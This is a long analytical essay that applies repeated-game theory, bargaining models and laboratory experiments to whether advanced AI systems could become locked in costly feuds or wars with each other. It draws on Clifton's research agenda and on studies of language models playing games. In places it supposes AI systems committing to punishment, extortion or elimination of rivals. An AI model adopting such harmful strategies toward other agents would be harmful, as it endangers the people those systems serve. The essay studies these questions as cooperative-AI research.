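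Many readers found the example contrived. One complaint was that a small group could break the equilibrium. If two prisoners both keep their dials at 30, the temperature is at most 98.6, which is better than 99, even if the other 98 punish them forever. Game theorists call an equilibrium *strong* if no group can gain by deviating together, and this one is not. The complaint is weaker for milder versions of the example. It would take 29 prisoners acting together if the required temperature were 80, and 58 if it were 60. With only two players, the only possible group is both of them, so they would have to agree to end the feud.

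Another reader simulated the prisoners as simple learning agents that tended to switch to whichever strategy had worked best. In all ten runs, every agent settled on 30 degrees within 10,000 steps. But the agents started with random strategies, so the simulation shows only that such a group is unlikely to drift into the 99-degree equilibrium, not that a group already there would escape. A commenter asked how long escape would take if everyone started at 99, and simulating that would have been the better test.

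The most serious complaint was that the prisoners have nothing to fight about, because they all want exactly the same thing. It is hard to see why anyone would punish a person for giving it to them.

### When players take turns

*Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1997) studies *pure coordination games*, in which all players' payoffs are identical apart from the units of measurement. Players move one at a time instead of all at once, and each action stays in place until that player's next turn. If the players are patient enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them nearly the highest payoff in the game.

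Taylor's prisoners are playing a pure coordination game, so the result applies to them if they adjust their dials one at a time. Suppose all the dials are at 30. A prisoner would turn its dial up only if it expected the others to punish it for not doing so. But a punisher would feel the same heat, and would punish only to avoid something worse. Each threat needs another behind it that is worse by at least a fixed amount, and this can't go on forever because the dials stop at 100. So nobody leaves 30. Starting from 99, each prisoner can turn its dial down knowing that the others will want to follow.

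This reasoning fails when everyone moves at once. Each prisoner may set the dial to 99 only because they expect the others to do the same, and no one can show beforehand that they intend something else.

The reply is much weaker when interests conflict. Lagunoff and Matsui themselves cite a 1995 theorem by Prajit Dutta that restores the folk theorem for alternating moves under full dimensionality. *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games* (Yoon, 2001) requires only that no two players have equivalent payoffs and that everyone gets a turn within some fixed number of rounds. Yoon's punishments grow longer when an offender deviates again before the others can respond. The running game meets the condition on payoffs, since one player's best outcome (5) leaves the other with 0. If its players took turns, sufficiently patient ones could still sustain an average of −2.75 each.

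Interests that nearly coincide are an intermediate case. Matsui and Lagunoff (2001), in *Are "Anti-Folk Theorems" in repeated games nongeneric?*, fixed a discount factor close to 1 and then considered games with payoffs close to those of a pure coordination game. When players move asynchronously, every equilibrium of these games is still close to the best outcome. The folk theorem instead fixes the payoffs and lets patience grow without limit, and then even a slight conflict of interest restores the bad equilibria. Turn-taking might therefore rule out a feud between two AI systems with nearly the same goals, provided they are not too patient, but it offers little protection if their goals are opposed.

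### Fighting with nothing to gain

The players in the running game can't negotiate, but a chance to bargain would not necessarily end a feud, even between players who understand their situation. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) showed that fighting is possible even when both sides know everything and any agreement they reach is permanent. Political scientists have usually explained war by private information, such as a state's knowledge of its own strength, or by the inability to make binding promises, neither of which this result requires.

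Two states bargain over a stream of benefits:

1. One state proposes a division.
2. If the other accepts, they divide the benefits that way forever and the game ends.
3. If it refuses, both choose whether to fight for one round. Without fighting, each gets its share under the status quo. Any attack leaves both with less.
4. In the next round the other state makes the proposal.

Slantchev chose assumptions that favour peace. Fighting captures nothing, and not fighting is an equilibrium of the conflict round. Even so, if the states are patient enough, there are equilibria in which both make offers they know the other will reject, fight for a fixed number of rounds, and then settle.

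Each state keeps fighting because, if it refused to fight or made a serious offer too early, the game would move to the equilibrium that is worst for that state, in which it settles immediately on very poor terms. It would accept those terms because the other side would otherwise hurt it. The prospect of this outcome can sustain fighting before any final division that gives each state more than its worst settlement.

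Suppose the benefits are worth 10 per round and the status quo is an even split. Fighting leaves both states with 0, and a state under attack can secure 1 at most. Under Slantchev's formulas, a state's worst settlement at δ = 0.99 is worth about 3.01 per round. If both states expect to fight for 50 rounds and then split the benefits evenly, each values that future at 5 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 3.03. This is slightly more than 3.01, so both fight for 50 rounds and then return to the even split.

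Better defences reduce the scope for such a war. If a state under attack could secure 3 instead of 1, its worst settlement would rise to about 4.01, and the longest fight that could end in an even split would drop to about 22 rounds. Making AI systems harder to hurt may therefore do more to prevent a feud than making them harder to destroy.

In the model, fighting ends on a date that both sides expect from the beginning. Slantchev argues that a major reason real wars end is that one side can no longer hurt the other. By the summer of 1945 few Japanese leaders expected to win, but Japan still had more than 2 million armed men, and its military hoped to inflict such heavy losses on an invading force that the United States would offer better terms. On Slantchev's account, the Soviet declaration of war and the rapid collapse of Japan's army in Manchuria ended that hope. North Vietnam, by contrast,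 kept its ability to kill American soldiers and eventually got the United States to withdraw. Slantchev acknowledges that the model cannot explain Japan's change of mind, because states in the model know from the start how much damage they can do.

Neither way out exists in the running game. The players cannot agree to end it, and Harm takes 4 from its target however long the feud has lasted. Invulnerable AI systems might still wear down each other's ability to attack, in which case the running game is too pessimistic on this point.

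### Grim trigger between advanced AI systems

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between very powerful AI systems, Clifton (2020) considers how developers might build systems that cooperate. The developers would agree on a measure of joint welfare for their systems to maximise. Each system would watch for signs that the other was departing from the plan, and switch to a punishment policy if it found any. In the most extreme version, this policy would make the other's payoff as low as possible.

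Clifton treats this as a generalisation of grim trigger and calls it "an extremely dangerous strategy for promoting cooperation", adding that grim trigger does poorly in empirical studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It is an equilibrium if each system can see what the other does and what the other observes, but a single false alarm would set off the full punishment.

This version is much more dangerous than ordinary grim trigger. In the running game, grim trigger falls back on Defect, so a false alarm lowers both players' payoffs from 3 to 1. If both systems instead switched permanently to Harm, their payoffs would fall to −4, which is worse than any equilibrium. Players who were free to reconsider would not stay there. But Clifton also expects machine intelligence to change agents' ability to make credible commitments. A system that had bound itself to punish might continue anyway,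 and payoffs could then stay below the folk theorem's floor of −3. Clifton suggests training more forgiving policies, closer to tit-for-tat, and choosing at random which one to deploy so that they are harder for opponents to exploit.

There is little evidence on whether AI systems would fall into feuds. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) had language models play attackers and defenders in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The two sides tended to hurt each other, but their penalties generally fell over the rounds, without any intervention, when the players were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B or Mistral Large, all now outdated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation varied between providers and between generations of models, so results for a few older systems may not carry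 over to newer ones. The models in its prisoner's dilemma were also told that they would play exactly ten rounds, and a known last round encourages defection. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma also contains nothing like Harm. A better test would let models hurt each other at the expense of their own payoffs, start them in the middle of a feud, and measure whether they stop.

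## The case that the theory predicts nothing by itself

At a δ of 0.99, lasting cooperation and the feud cycle of three rounds of Harm and one of Defect are both subgame-perfect equilibria of the running game, with the same players and payoffs. The third view is that the folk theorem only describes a set of possible outcomes, so a prediction requires something more to pick one of them.

Economists have complained about this for decades. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, final version 2018), a survey of laboratory experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette quote Jean Tirole's remark that the multiplicity of equilibria is "an embarrassment of riches". Fudenberg and Maskin later called the theory of repeated games somewhat disappointing for the same reason.

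In the running game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any equal average payoff above −3 and up to 3, as well as many unequal ones. Patience widens the range of sustainable payoffs at both ends. At δ = 0.3, players can sustain full cooperation only by threatening to use Harm, and they can also sustain a feud averaging −1.5 each. At δ = 0.9, they can cooperate without that threat, but they can also sustain a feud averaging −2.75. Invulnerability further widens the range of sustainable payoffs by raising δ and ruling out quitting.

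### Payoff dominance and focal points

An equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* if every player does better in it than in any other equilibrium. The optimists' appeal to a common interest relies on this criterion, but it doesn't settle how the players divide the gains. Suppose one player defects in every second round while the other always cooperates. The first averages about 4 and the second about 1.5, and patient players can sustain this as an equilibrium too. The exploiter prefers it to mutual cooperation and the victim doesn't, so the running game has no payoff-dominant equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is only the best of the equilibria that give both players the same payoff.

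Focal points could fill this gap. An arrangement in which one player defects every second round is an unlikely focal point, because the players would need a reason to choose which of them defects. Long feud cycles are also unlikely, because two players who had never communicated would have to expect the same number of rounds of Harm before each pause. If one expected two and the other three, each would see the other's move in the third round as a deviation.

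Mutual defection is as simple and symmetric as mutual cooperation, and it's the only equilibrium of a single round. After a long fight, both sides may expect more fighting. There is no formula for what stands out to a player, so focal points are usually more useful for explaining an outcome afterwards than for predicting it.

### How confident a cooperator must be

*Risk dominance*, a criterion due to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, does give a number. The risk-dominant strategy is the better one for a player who doesn't know what the other will do and treats the possibilities as equally likely. A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, so economists usually compare only two, grim trigger and always defecting.

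Let p be the probability that the other player uses grim trigger. With the same payoffs as in the earlier example of selection in a population, grim trigger is at least as good as always defecting if

3p + δ(1 − p) ≥ (5 − 4δ)p + (1 − p)

For δ of at least 0.5, this rearranges to

p ≥ (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1)

Grim trigger first becomes an equilibrium at δ = 0.5, but at that value a player should use it only if certain that the other player will too. At δ = 0.6 the required probability is exactly 1/2, so cooperation is risk-dominant from that value upwards. At δ = 0.9 a 6% chance that the other player will use grim trigger is enough.

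The usual equilibrium condition compares cooperating with defecting against a player who is already cooperating, so it ignores the 0 that a cooperator earns when the other player defects. Spagnolo and Blonski, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, pointed out that models of collusion ignore this payoff too. They found that, once it is included, always defecting risk-dominates every cooperative equilibrium over a significant range of payoffs and discount factors. In the running game, this happens at discount factors from 0.5 to 0.6. Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels, in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead derived a threshold from axioms. It is always stricter than the standard one, and it predicted behaviour well in an experiment.

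The payoff from cooperating while the other side defects may matter a great deal between AI systems. In the running game, harm alone does not make cooperation riskier, because it lowers the target's payoff by 4 whether the target cooperates or defects. But suppose cooperating meant opening one's systems to inspection, so that a cooperator whose partner defected got −4 instead of 0. Grim trigger would still be an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5, but it would be risk-dominant only when δ is above about 0.78.

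The table shows how likely the other player must be to cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. The last column replaces grim trigger with the harsher strategy of answering any deviation with a round of mutual Harm.

| δ | Grim trigger | Grim trigger, if a lone cooperator gets −4 | Threat of a round of Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | never | never | 45% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 83% | 26% |
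| 0.75 | 20% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 24% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 14% |

The threat of Harm makes cooperation less risky for impatient players (δ < 0.75) and more risky for patient ones (δ > 0.75). Against a player who always defects, grim trigger loses 1 in the first round and nothing after that. The harsher strategy keeps punishing a player who never gives in, so it loses 1 in every round. These continuing losses are the larger concern for a patient player.

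Risk dominance can also be applied to feuds. Suppose δ = 0.99 and the feud is a repeating cycle of three rounds of Harm and one of Defect. A player choosing between this feud and grim trigger should start the feud only if at least 92% sure that the other player will too. If the alternative is always defecting, the threshold is 81%. Players meeting for the first time would rarely have grounds for such confidence, so the criterion counts heavily against this feud as a starting point. It counts much less against a feud that has lasted a while, because each side then has good reason to be that sure.

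Players need less confidence in each other's participation to join a milder feud. Suppose they alternate one round of Harm with one of Defect, and restart from Harm after any deviation. A player should join if the chance that the other is doing this exceeds 66% when the alternative is grim trigger, or 40% when the alternative is always defecting. The second threshold is below half because using Harm on someone who only defects loses a player 1 per round, while refusing to join a feud that the other side is fighting loses about 1.5. This feud is therefore risk-dominant over mutual defection, although it gives each player about −1.5 instead of 1. Patient players who rely on risk dominance will still choose cooperation over either, but if they have ruled cooperation out, they will choose the feud over mutual defection.

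### What people do

Laboratory experiments can show which criterion describes real players. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports an experiment in which 266 New York University students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on computers. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability of either 1/2 or 3/4. When it ended, the students started another with new, randomly assigned partners, and each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games. In each round, both players got 25 points if both defected and 32, 40 or 48 points if both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector got 50 points and the cooperator got 12. The two probabilities and three point values for mutual cooperation made six versions of the game, and each student played only one.

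The table shows how often students cooperated in the first round, averaged over all their games. "Belief needed" is how likely the partner must be to use grim trigger for grim trigger to be better than always defecting.

| Chance of continuing | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Is cooperation an equilibrium? | Belief needed | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | no | none is enough | 10% |
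| 1/2 | 40 | yes | 72% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | yes | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | yes | 81% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | yes | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | yes | 16% | 85% |

Students learned to defect when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Their cooperation rate fell from 29% in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to under 6% about a hundred rounds later. The rate also fell, from 31% to 22%, when cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. It rose only when cooperation was risk-dominant, from 47% to 71%, and even then students in three of the nine such sessions cooperated less in the last game than in the first.

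Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation may have to be an equilibrium to take hold among experienced players, but that neither this nor risk dominance is sufficient. To see whether more practice would help, they estimated how each student's beliefs changed with experience and simulated 1,000 further sessions. With a payoff of 48, cooperation rose to almost 100% when the continuation probability was 3/4 but stayed at around 40% when it was 1/2, although cooperation was risk-dominant in both cases.

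The same pattern appears in the larger survey, which covers 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 papers. By their fifteenth repeated game, people cooperated in the first round 17% of the time when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, 53% when it could, and 63% when it was risk-dominant. Dal Bó and Fréchette also estimated how the continuation probability affects first-round cooperation. Their estimates use the payoffs of the running game without Harm, except that defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5.

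| Chance of continuing | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The prospect of future rounds barely affected beginners. This may be why the earliest experiments, where people played each version only once, found a weak effect. With the running game's payoffs, the estimates for the fifteenth game imply that people would cooperate about 43% of the time when the probability of another round is 0.5, 64% when it is 0.75 and 75% when it is 0.9.

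The experiments also support the argument about lone cooperators. Two of the versions that Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels tested had the same continuation probability of 0.75 and the same temptation to defect, so grim trigger's equilibrium condition was identical. In the running game's units, a lone cooperator received −1 in the first version and −15 in the second, which raised the required belief from 33% to 80%. Dal Bó and Fréchette single out the second as a case where very few people cooperated even though cooperation was an equilibrium.

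Chance also affected whether people cooperated. A person whose previous partner had cooperated in the first round was 12 percentage points more likely to do so in the next game, usually against somebody else. A previous game of 15 rounds instead of 5 raised the likelihood by 6 points. Groups with identical payoffs could therefore drift towards different outcomes because of whom their members met early on.

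This is good evidence against assuming players will find the best equilibrium available. It is much weaker evidence about feuds, because every game in the survey's pooled data had only two actions, cooperate and defect. The students could also start again with new partners after a bad game, which two invulnerable players cannot do.

### What learning settles

Players who start out unsure of each other might learn to play an equilibrium. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this can happen. Each player in their model begins with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule after every round, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. The main condition is that the beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that a player never gives zero probability to something that can happen. The players' forecasts then become accurate along the path of play, and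 their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

John Nachbar objected that the conditions can contradict each other. Suppose each player considers a list of strategies that the other might use. A player's best response may not be on the other player's list, in which case the other's beliefs contain no grain of truth. Making the lists longer also changes the best responses, so the problem can return. Nachbar showed that for many games no set of beliefs satisfies both conditions if players must predict and respond well after every possible history. In 2022 Thomas Norman showed that it is enough for them to do so along the path they actually follow, except in a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. The running game is outside that class.

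Kang extends the result to language models, which do not reliably choose the best response to their beliefs. In Kang's model, an agent draws one guess about its opponent's strategy at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each guess is, and plays a best response to that guess. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two such draws would differ. An agent that gives one strategy a 90% chance and another 10% loses at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18 on average. As evidence accumulates, the loss shrinks towards zero and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that the opponent's true strategy is on the agent's finite list of guesses and that the agent eventually rules out every alternative that would call for a different response.

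None of these theorems determines which equilibrium the players will approach. Suppose the two players in the running game have a δ of 0.8, and each thinks the other will either use grim trigger or always defect. Cooperating is then the better choice for a player who believes the probability of grim trigger is above 1/7, or about 14%.

- If both start out giving grim trigger a 20% chance, both cooperate, see the other cooperate, and continue forever.
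- If both start at 10%, both defect, and each takes the other's defection as confirmation.
- If one starts at 20% and the other at 10%, one cooperates once and gets 0, after which both defect forever.

Every player here learns correctly, and each pair ends up in a Nash equilibrium, but their initial beliefs determine which one. Patient players who were each almost certain of facing a feud would start one, which would confirm their beliefs.

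Kang tested the theory with Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against a copy of itself in five games: a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game in which the players prefer different meeting points, a game of competing store promotions, a market where buyers cannot see quality in advance, and a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after each further round. Kang compared three ways of choosing an action. In the first, the model answered directly with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it. In the third, it guessed the opponent's whole strategy, and a program simulated future rounds to find the best reply.

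The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium, with the range across the five games.

| | Any equilibrium | A cooperative equilibrium described in the prompt | The same, with payoffs unknown at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predicting the next move | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Guessing the whole strategy | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

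The first column counts mutual defection as a success, so the model could get a perfect score in the prisoner's dilemma without ever cooperating. In the other two columns, the prompt described one cooperative arrangement and instructed the model to expect its opponent to follow it. The high scores there show that the model could carry out a cooperative plan it was given, but not that it would have chosen that plan unaided.

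Predicting only the next move fails because the best immediate reply to a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect, so expecting cooperation gives a player that looks one round ahead no reason to cooperate. A player that looked further ahead would have needed very little encouragement. With at least 200 rounds to come and Kang's payoffs, grim trigger beats always defecting if the opponent has more than about a 0.8% chance of using it. In the running game, a player that looked only one round ahead would always defect, but it would never start a feud.

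If starting beliefs decide the outcome, whatever shapes those beliefs selects the equilibrium. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) define cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. They argue that greater skill at solving tasks will not produce this process. The timing and scale of an AI system's deployment, among other details, could determine which equilibrium a society reaches, and a bad one may be hard or impossible to leave. This is a position paper and does not measure any of these effects, but its main claim fits the examples above, in which the players who ended in mutual defection reasoned as well as those who cooperated.

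### Players who can read each other's code

AI systems may be able to inspect each other in ways that people cannot. This can make cooperation an equilibrium even when the game lasts a single round, but it would not remove the uncertainty. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for games in which each player submits a computer program to act for it, and each program can read the other's source code. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

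But program equilibrium has a folk theorem of its own, which covers the same feasible, individually rational payoffs as the one for repeated games. In a single round of the running game, suppose both players submit this program:

1. If the other program is identical, use Harm with probability 3/4 and Defect otherwise.
2. If the other program differs in any way, use Harm.

Two copies of the program earn −2.75 each on average, because each starts from 1, loses 0.75 by attacking and loses 3 by being attacked. A player who submits any other program faces certain Harm and gets at most −3. Two fully transparent players can therefore be stuck at the same average payoff as in the feud cycle, even in a game played only once.

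Comparing code also creates a coordination problem. Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will defect against each other if one contains an extra space. Researchers have designed programs that depend less on exact wording, including one that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. According to *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), this program cannot reach as broad a set of cooperative outcomes as the folk theorems for repeated games allow.

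Kovarik and colleagues study a different kind of transparency, in which two AI agents watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. One simulation isn't enough to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Agents who have seen it know that they are in the real world, where nothing they do can affect their opponent's choice, so they defect. The simulated agents therefore watch a simulation too, as do the agents in that simulation, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device doesn't run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. An agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated, and only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs.

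This arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and each level above it to the next round. With a 1% chance of refusal, the probability that the real agents have exactly k simulations below them is 0.01 × 0.99ᵏ. A discounted average with δ = 0.99 gives the same weight to the payoff k rounds after the first. Under grim trigger, as in a repeated game, an agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection in one of the simulations. An agent gains from defecting only if it is real, and it is much more likely to be simulated.

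The folk theorems also apply here, so outcomes that nobody would want can still be equilibria. Kovarik and colleagues note that agents can use grim trigger for extortion, for example by requiring one of them to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations below it is divisible by ten. With the running game's payoffs, the victim would average about 2.7 and the exploiter about 3.2. The feud cycle is also an equilibrium. The two agents would see their simulated copies attack each other in about three of every four simulations, and would then take the next action in the cycle.

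## What changes if a rival could be eliminated after all

All three views assume that both players will still be there in the next round. If a fight can remove one of them for good, patience can become a reason to fight, because a patient player puts a high value on a future without its rival.

Economists have studied this possibility since at least the 1990s. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) describes a model of conflict in which the outcome is more wasteful when the players value the future more. It is also more wasteful when the players start with more resources, when those resources can grow faster, and when fighting is more effective.

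Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, explained why two sides might go to war even though both would gain in the short run by settling. If winning today makes it easier to win tomorrow, the gains from war compound. A settlement divides what is available now but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. In Slantchev's model, by contrast, neither side can capture anything by fighting.

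McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, give a simple version of the argument. Neither side can commit to disarming, so both pay for arms in every round, even when they don't fight. They can still agree on how to divide each round's prize. A fight destroys part of the current prize, and the winner takes the rest and every later prize. The loser can never fight again, so the winner no longer needs arms.

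### Fighting to stop paying for arms

The running game cannot show this effect, because nothing in it carries over from one round to the next. Suppose instead that two equally strong players divide a prize of 1 in every round, and each pays 0.05 for arms. A fight destroys half of the current prize. Each player has an even chance of winning, and the winner keeps the whole prize in every later round and disarms. (In this example δ leaves out the risk of losing a fight, which the calculation counts separately.)

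Settling gives each player 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 per round. Fighting gives an expected 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 in the current round, which is 0.25 less. In every later round it gives an even chance of 1, worth 0.5, which is 0.05 more than settling. Fighting is therefore better if

0.05 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.25

This holds when δ is above 5/6, or about 0.83. Players with a δ of 0.9 would fight here, even though that is more than enough for cooperation in the running game.

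The gain from fighting comes from ending the two players' arms spending, which totals 0.1 per round. The chance to capture the prize adds nothing to this gain, since an even chance of the whole prize is worth no more on average than a certain half. If arms were free, fighting would therefore never be worthwhile.

The result therefore depends on how players feel about risk. Suppose a player values the prize at the square root of its amount, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. A guaranteed 0.45 is then worth about 0.67, while an even chance of 1 or nothing is worth 0.5. Such a player would prefer to settle at every δ.

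The threshold also depends on how much the players spend on arms. When McBride and Skaperdas let the players choose, spending rises steeply with δ, because victory is worth more to a patient player. If each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on arms, the threshold in this example falls from 0.83 to about 0.44. At a δ of 0.9, each player would spend nearly 2.4 on a single fight, which is more than the entire prize from two rounds. Few real rivals could afford this, so a lack of funds might keep them from fighting.

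### When elimination is unlikely

Now suppose that a fight removes the loser only with probability e. Otherwise both players survive and face the same choice in the next round. If e is 0, a fight costs each player 0.25 and changes nothing, so settling is better at every δ. (Threats could still sustain a feud.) If e is above 0, fighting once pays when

δ/(1 − δ) > 0.5/(0.1e)

The last column of the table gives the average length of the game at the threshold, assuming δ represents only the chance of another round.

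| Chance that a fight eliminates the loser | Fighting pays if δ is above | Average length of game at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.833 | 6 rounds |
| 10% | 0.980 | 51 rounds |
| 1% | 0.998 | 501 rounds |
| 0.1% | 0.9998 | 5,001 rounds |
| 0 | never | n/a |

The threshold is the same for a player who plans to keep fighting until one side is eliminated, which takes 100 fights on average when e is 1%.

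In this model, sufficiently patient players will be tempted to fight if there is any fixed chance of eliminating a rival. This matters for the folk theorem because the theorem concerns what happens as δ approaches 1. A player that is almost impossible to eliminate may behave very differently from an invulnerable one if both are extremely patient.

For a given level of patience, though, a small enough chance of elimination doesn't make fighting worthwhile. At a δ of 0.99, fighting is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 5% chance of eliminating the loser. Two AI systems could therefore lack this incentive to fight without being strictly invulnerable, if their defences keep the chance of elimination low enough for their level of patience.

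### Why not disarm?

Both players would do better if they disarmed and split the prize, getting 0.5 each. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, an earlier version of the same paper, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) explain that their result does not contradict the folk theorem because trigger strategies rely on the victim of a betrayal being able to retaliate, and an eliminated victim can't. They add that equilibria with disarmament might exist alongside the equilibrium with war, in which case a longer future would not clearly favour either.

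The example shows how much this depends on e. Suppose both players have disarmed, and one secretly spends 0.05 on arms and attacks, which guarantees victory over an unarmed rival. If one victory is decisive, the attack is worthwhile at any δ above 1/11, or about 0.09, so only very impatient players can stay disarmed. If the attack eliminates the rival only 1% of the time, a surviving victim can rearm and fight until one side is gone. This threat deters the attack up to a δ of about 0.9998. Above that, the players are so patient that the losses from even a long war are small compared with what they might win.

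Near-invulnerability therefore makes disarmament much easier to sustain, though not for arbitrarily patient players. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) finds a related limit in a model of two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only as far as what Fearon calls a "war constraint" allows.

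In larger groups, the power to eliminate can also support cooperation. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) studies a group that can expel members who defect. Expulsion may also hurt the remaining members, which makes the threat less credible, but the paper shows that it can work even when the number of rounds is finite. Two rivals have no group to do the expelling, so ostracism helps only where several AI systems would act together against an aggressor.

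### Do people fight more when the future is longer?

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students chose once between "split" (settling) and "flip" (fighting), and the result applied to all later rounds. The prize was 100 points per round and each student paid a fee of 30, so splitting earned each of them 20 per round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner earned 40 in the first round and 100 in every later round, while the loser lost 30 in the first round and then earned nothing. With these numbers, fighting has the higher expected payoff when the chance of another round is above 1/3.

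| Chance of continuing | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Students who chose to fight | Matches in which both settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The prospect of later rounds more than doubled the share of students who chose to fight. By contrast, Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* had found that a longer future reduced opportunism in prisoner's dilemmas with the same three continuation probabilities.

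The students responded less precisely than the theory predicts. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 raised the advantage of fighting from 15 points to 75, but the share who fought hardly changed. More importantly, the students made only one choice per match, so they could not make threats or build trust. The experiment shows that many people recognise the value of a permanent victory, but it does not show that they would give up an established peace to get it.

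Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested a different reason for fighting, which is that one side expects to grow weaker. Two players divided a resource worth 1 in each round:

1. Player A proposed a division.
2. If player B accepted, they divided the resource that way for the round.
3. If B refused, each paid 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game.

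A had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on. A could not credibly promise to be generous after becoming stronger, so B had a reason to fight immediately.

With a 0.7 chance of another round, fighting immediately is worth about 2.13 to B. Even if A gave up the entire resource in the first round, B could expect only about 1.56 from peace, because A's later offers would fall to 0.24. B should therefore refuse every first offer. With a 0.3 chance of another round, however, B should accept an offer of about 0.73.

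Thirty-six people took part at each continuation probability, and everyone played all their opponents twice. The first time, they refused first-round offers at almost the same rate under both probabilities (54% at a continuation probability of 0.7 and 55% at 0.3). The second time, they refused 63% at 0.7 and 51% at 0.3, a difference that was only weakly significant. The gap was much clearer, at 61% against 35%, among offers of at least 0.7, which a player with a short future should usually accept.

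These results support the prediction about patience, but people with a short future still fought far more often than the theory predicts. Tingley's players also needed practice before the length of the future made much difference. AI systems that calculate better than students might follow the theory more closely, and so go to war more when the future is long and less when it is short.

Repetition does not always have this effect, even when power is shifting. In *Preventive wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2023), a rising power made offers to a declining one in two stages, and its odds of winning a war improved between them. Repeated interaction made war less likely, as did communication and letting the rising power commit to its later offers. It may matter whether players expect to meet again after a war, because those who do have to worry about revenge. In Tingley's game, there was never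 a second war.

### Retaliation in the laboratory

The same researchers had earlier studied what happens when an attack can destroy both sides. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports an experiment in which pairs of students at Monash University earned money from lotteries over 12 rounds. In each round, they could also buy one "rocket" for 1 Australian dollar or spend 1.50 on a strike. They had one last chance to strike in a thirteenth round.

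A player with more rockets than its opponent could strike safely. The victim lost everything it had earned so far and 90% of its later lottery winnings, and could not strike back. If both players had the same number, a strike destroyed both players. A player that struck with fewer rockets destroyed only itself.

Retaliation was therefore possible only when the players were equally armed. In one version, both players started with no rockets and could stay equal by buying at the same rate. In another, one player started with half a rocket, so the two could never be equal and the stronger player never had to fear retaliation. Strikes occurred in 13 of 29 pairs (45%) in the first version and 21 of 30 (70%) in the second.

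In 12 pairs in the first version, both players bought a rocket in every round and neither ever attacked. In the other 17 pairs, one player gained a lead, and 13 of these pairs ended in an attack. The students chose whether to keep up, so their temperaments may explain part of this difference.

Two further versions had fewer strikes. When players couldn't see how many rockets the other had, only 3 of 29 pairs ended in a strike, which suggests that the possibility of retaliation can deter about as well as the certainty of it. Strikes fell from 70% to 27% of pairs when the unequal players could also bargain over 7 dollars in each round, a source of income that an attack would have ended.

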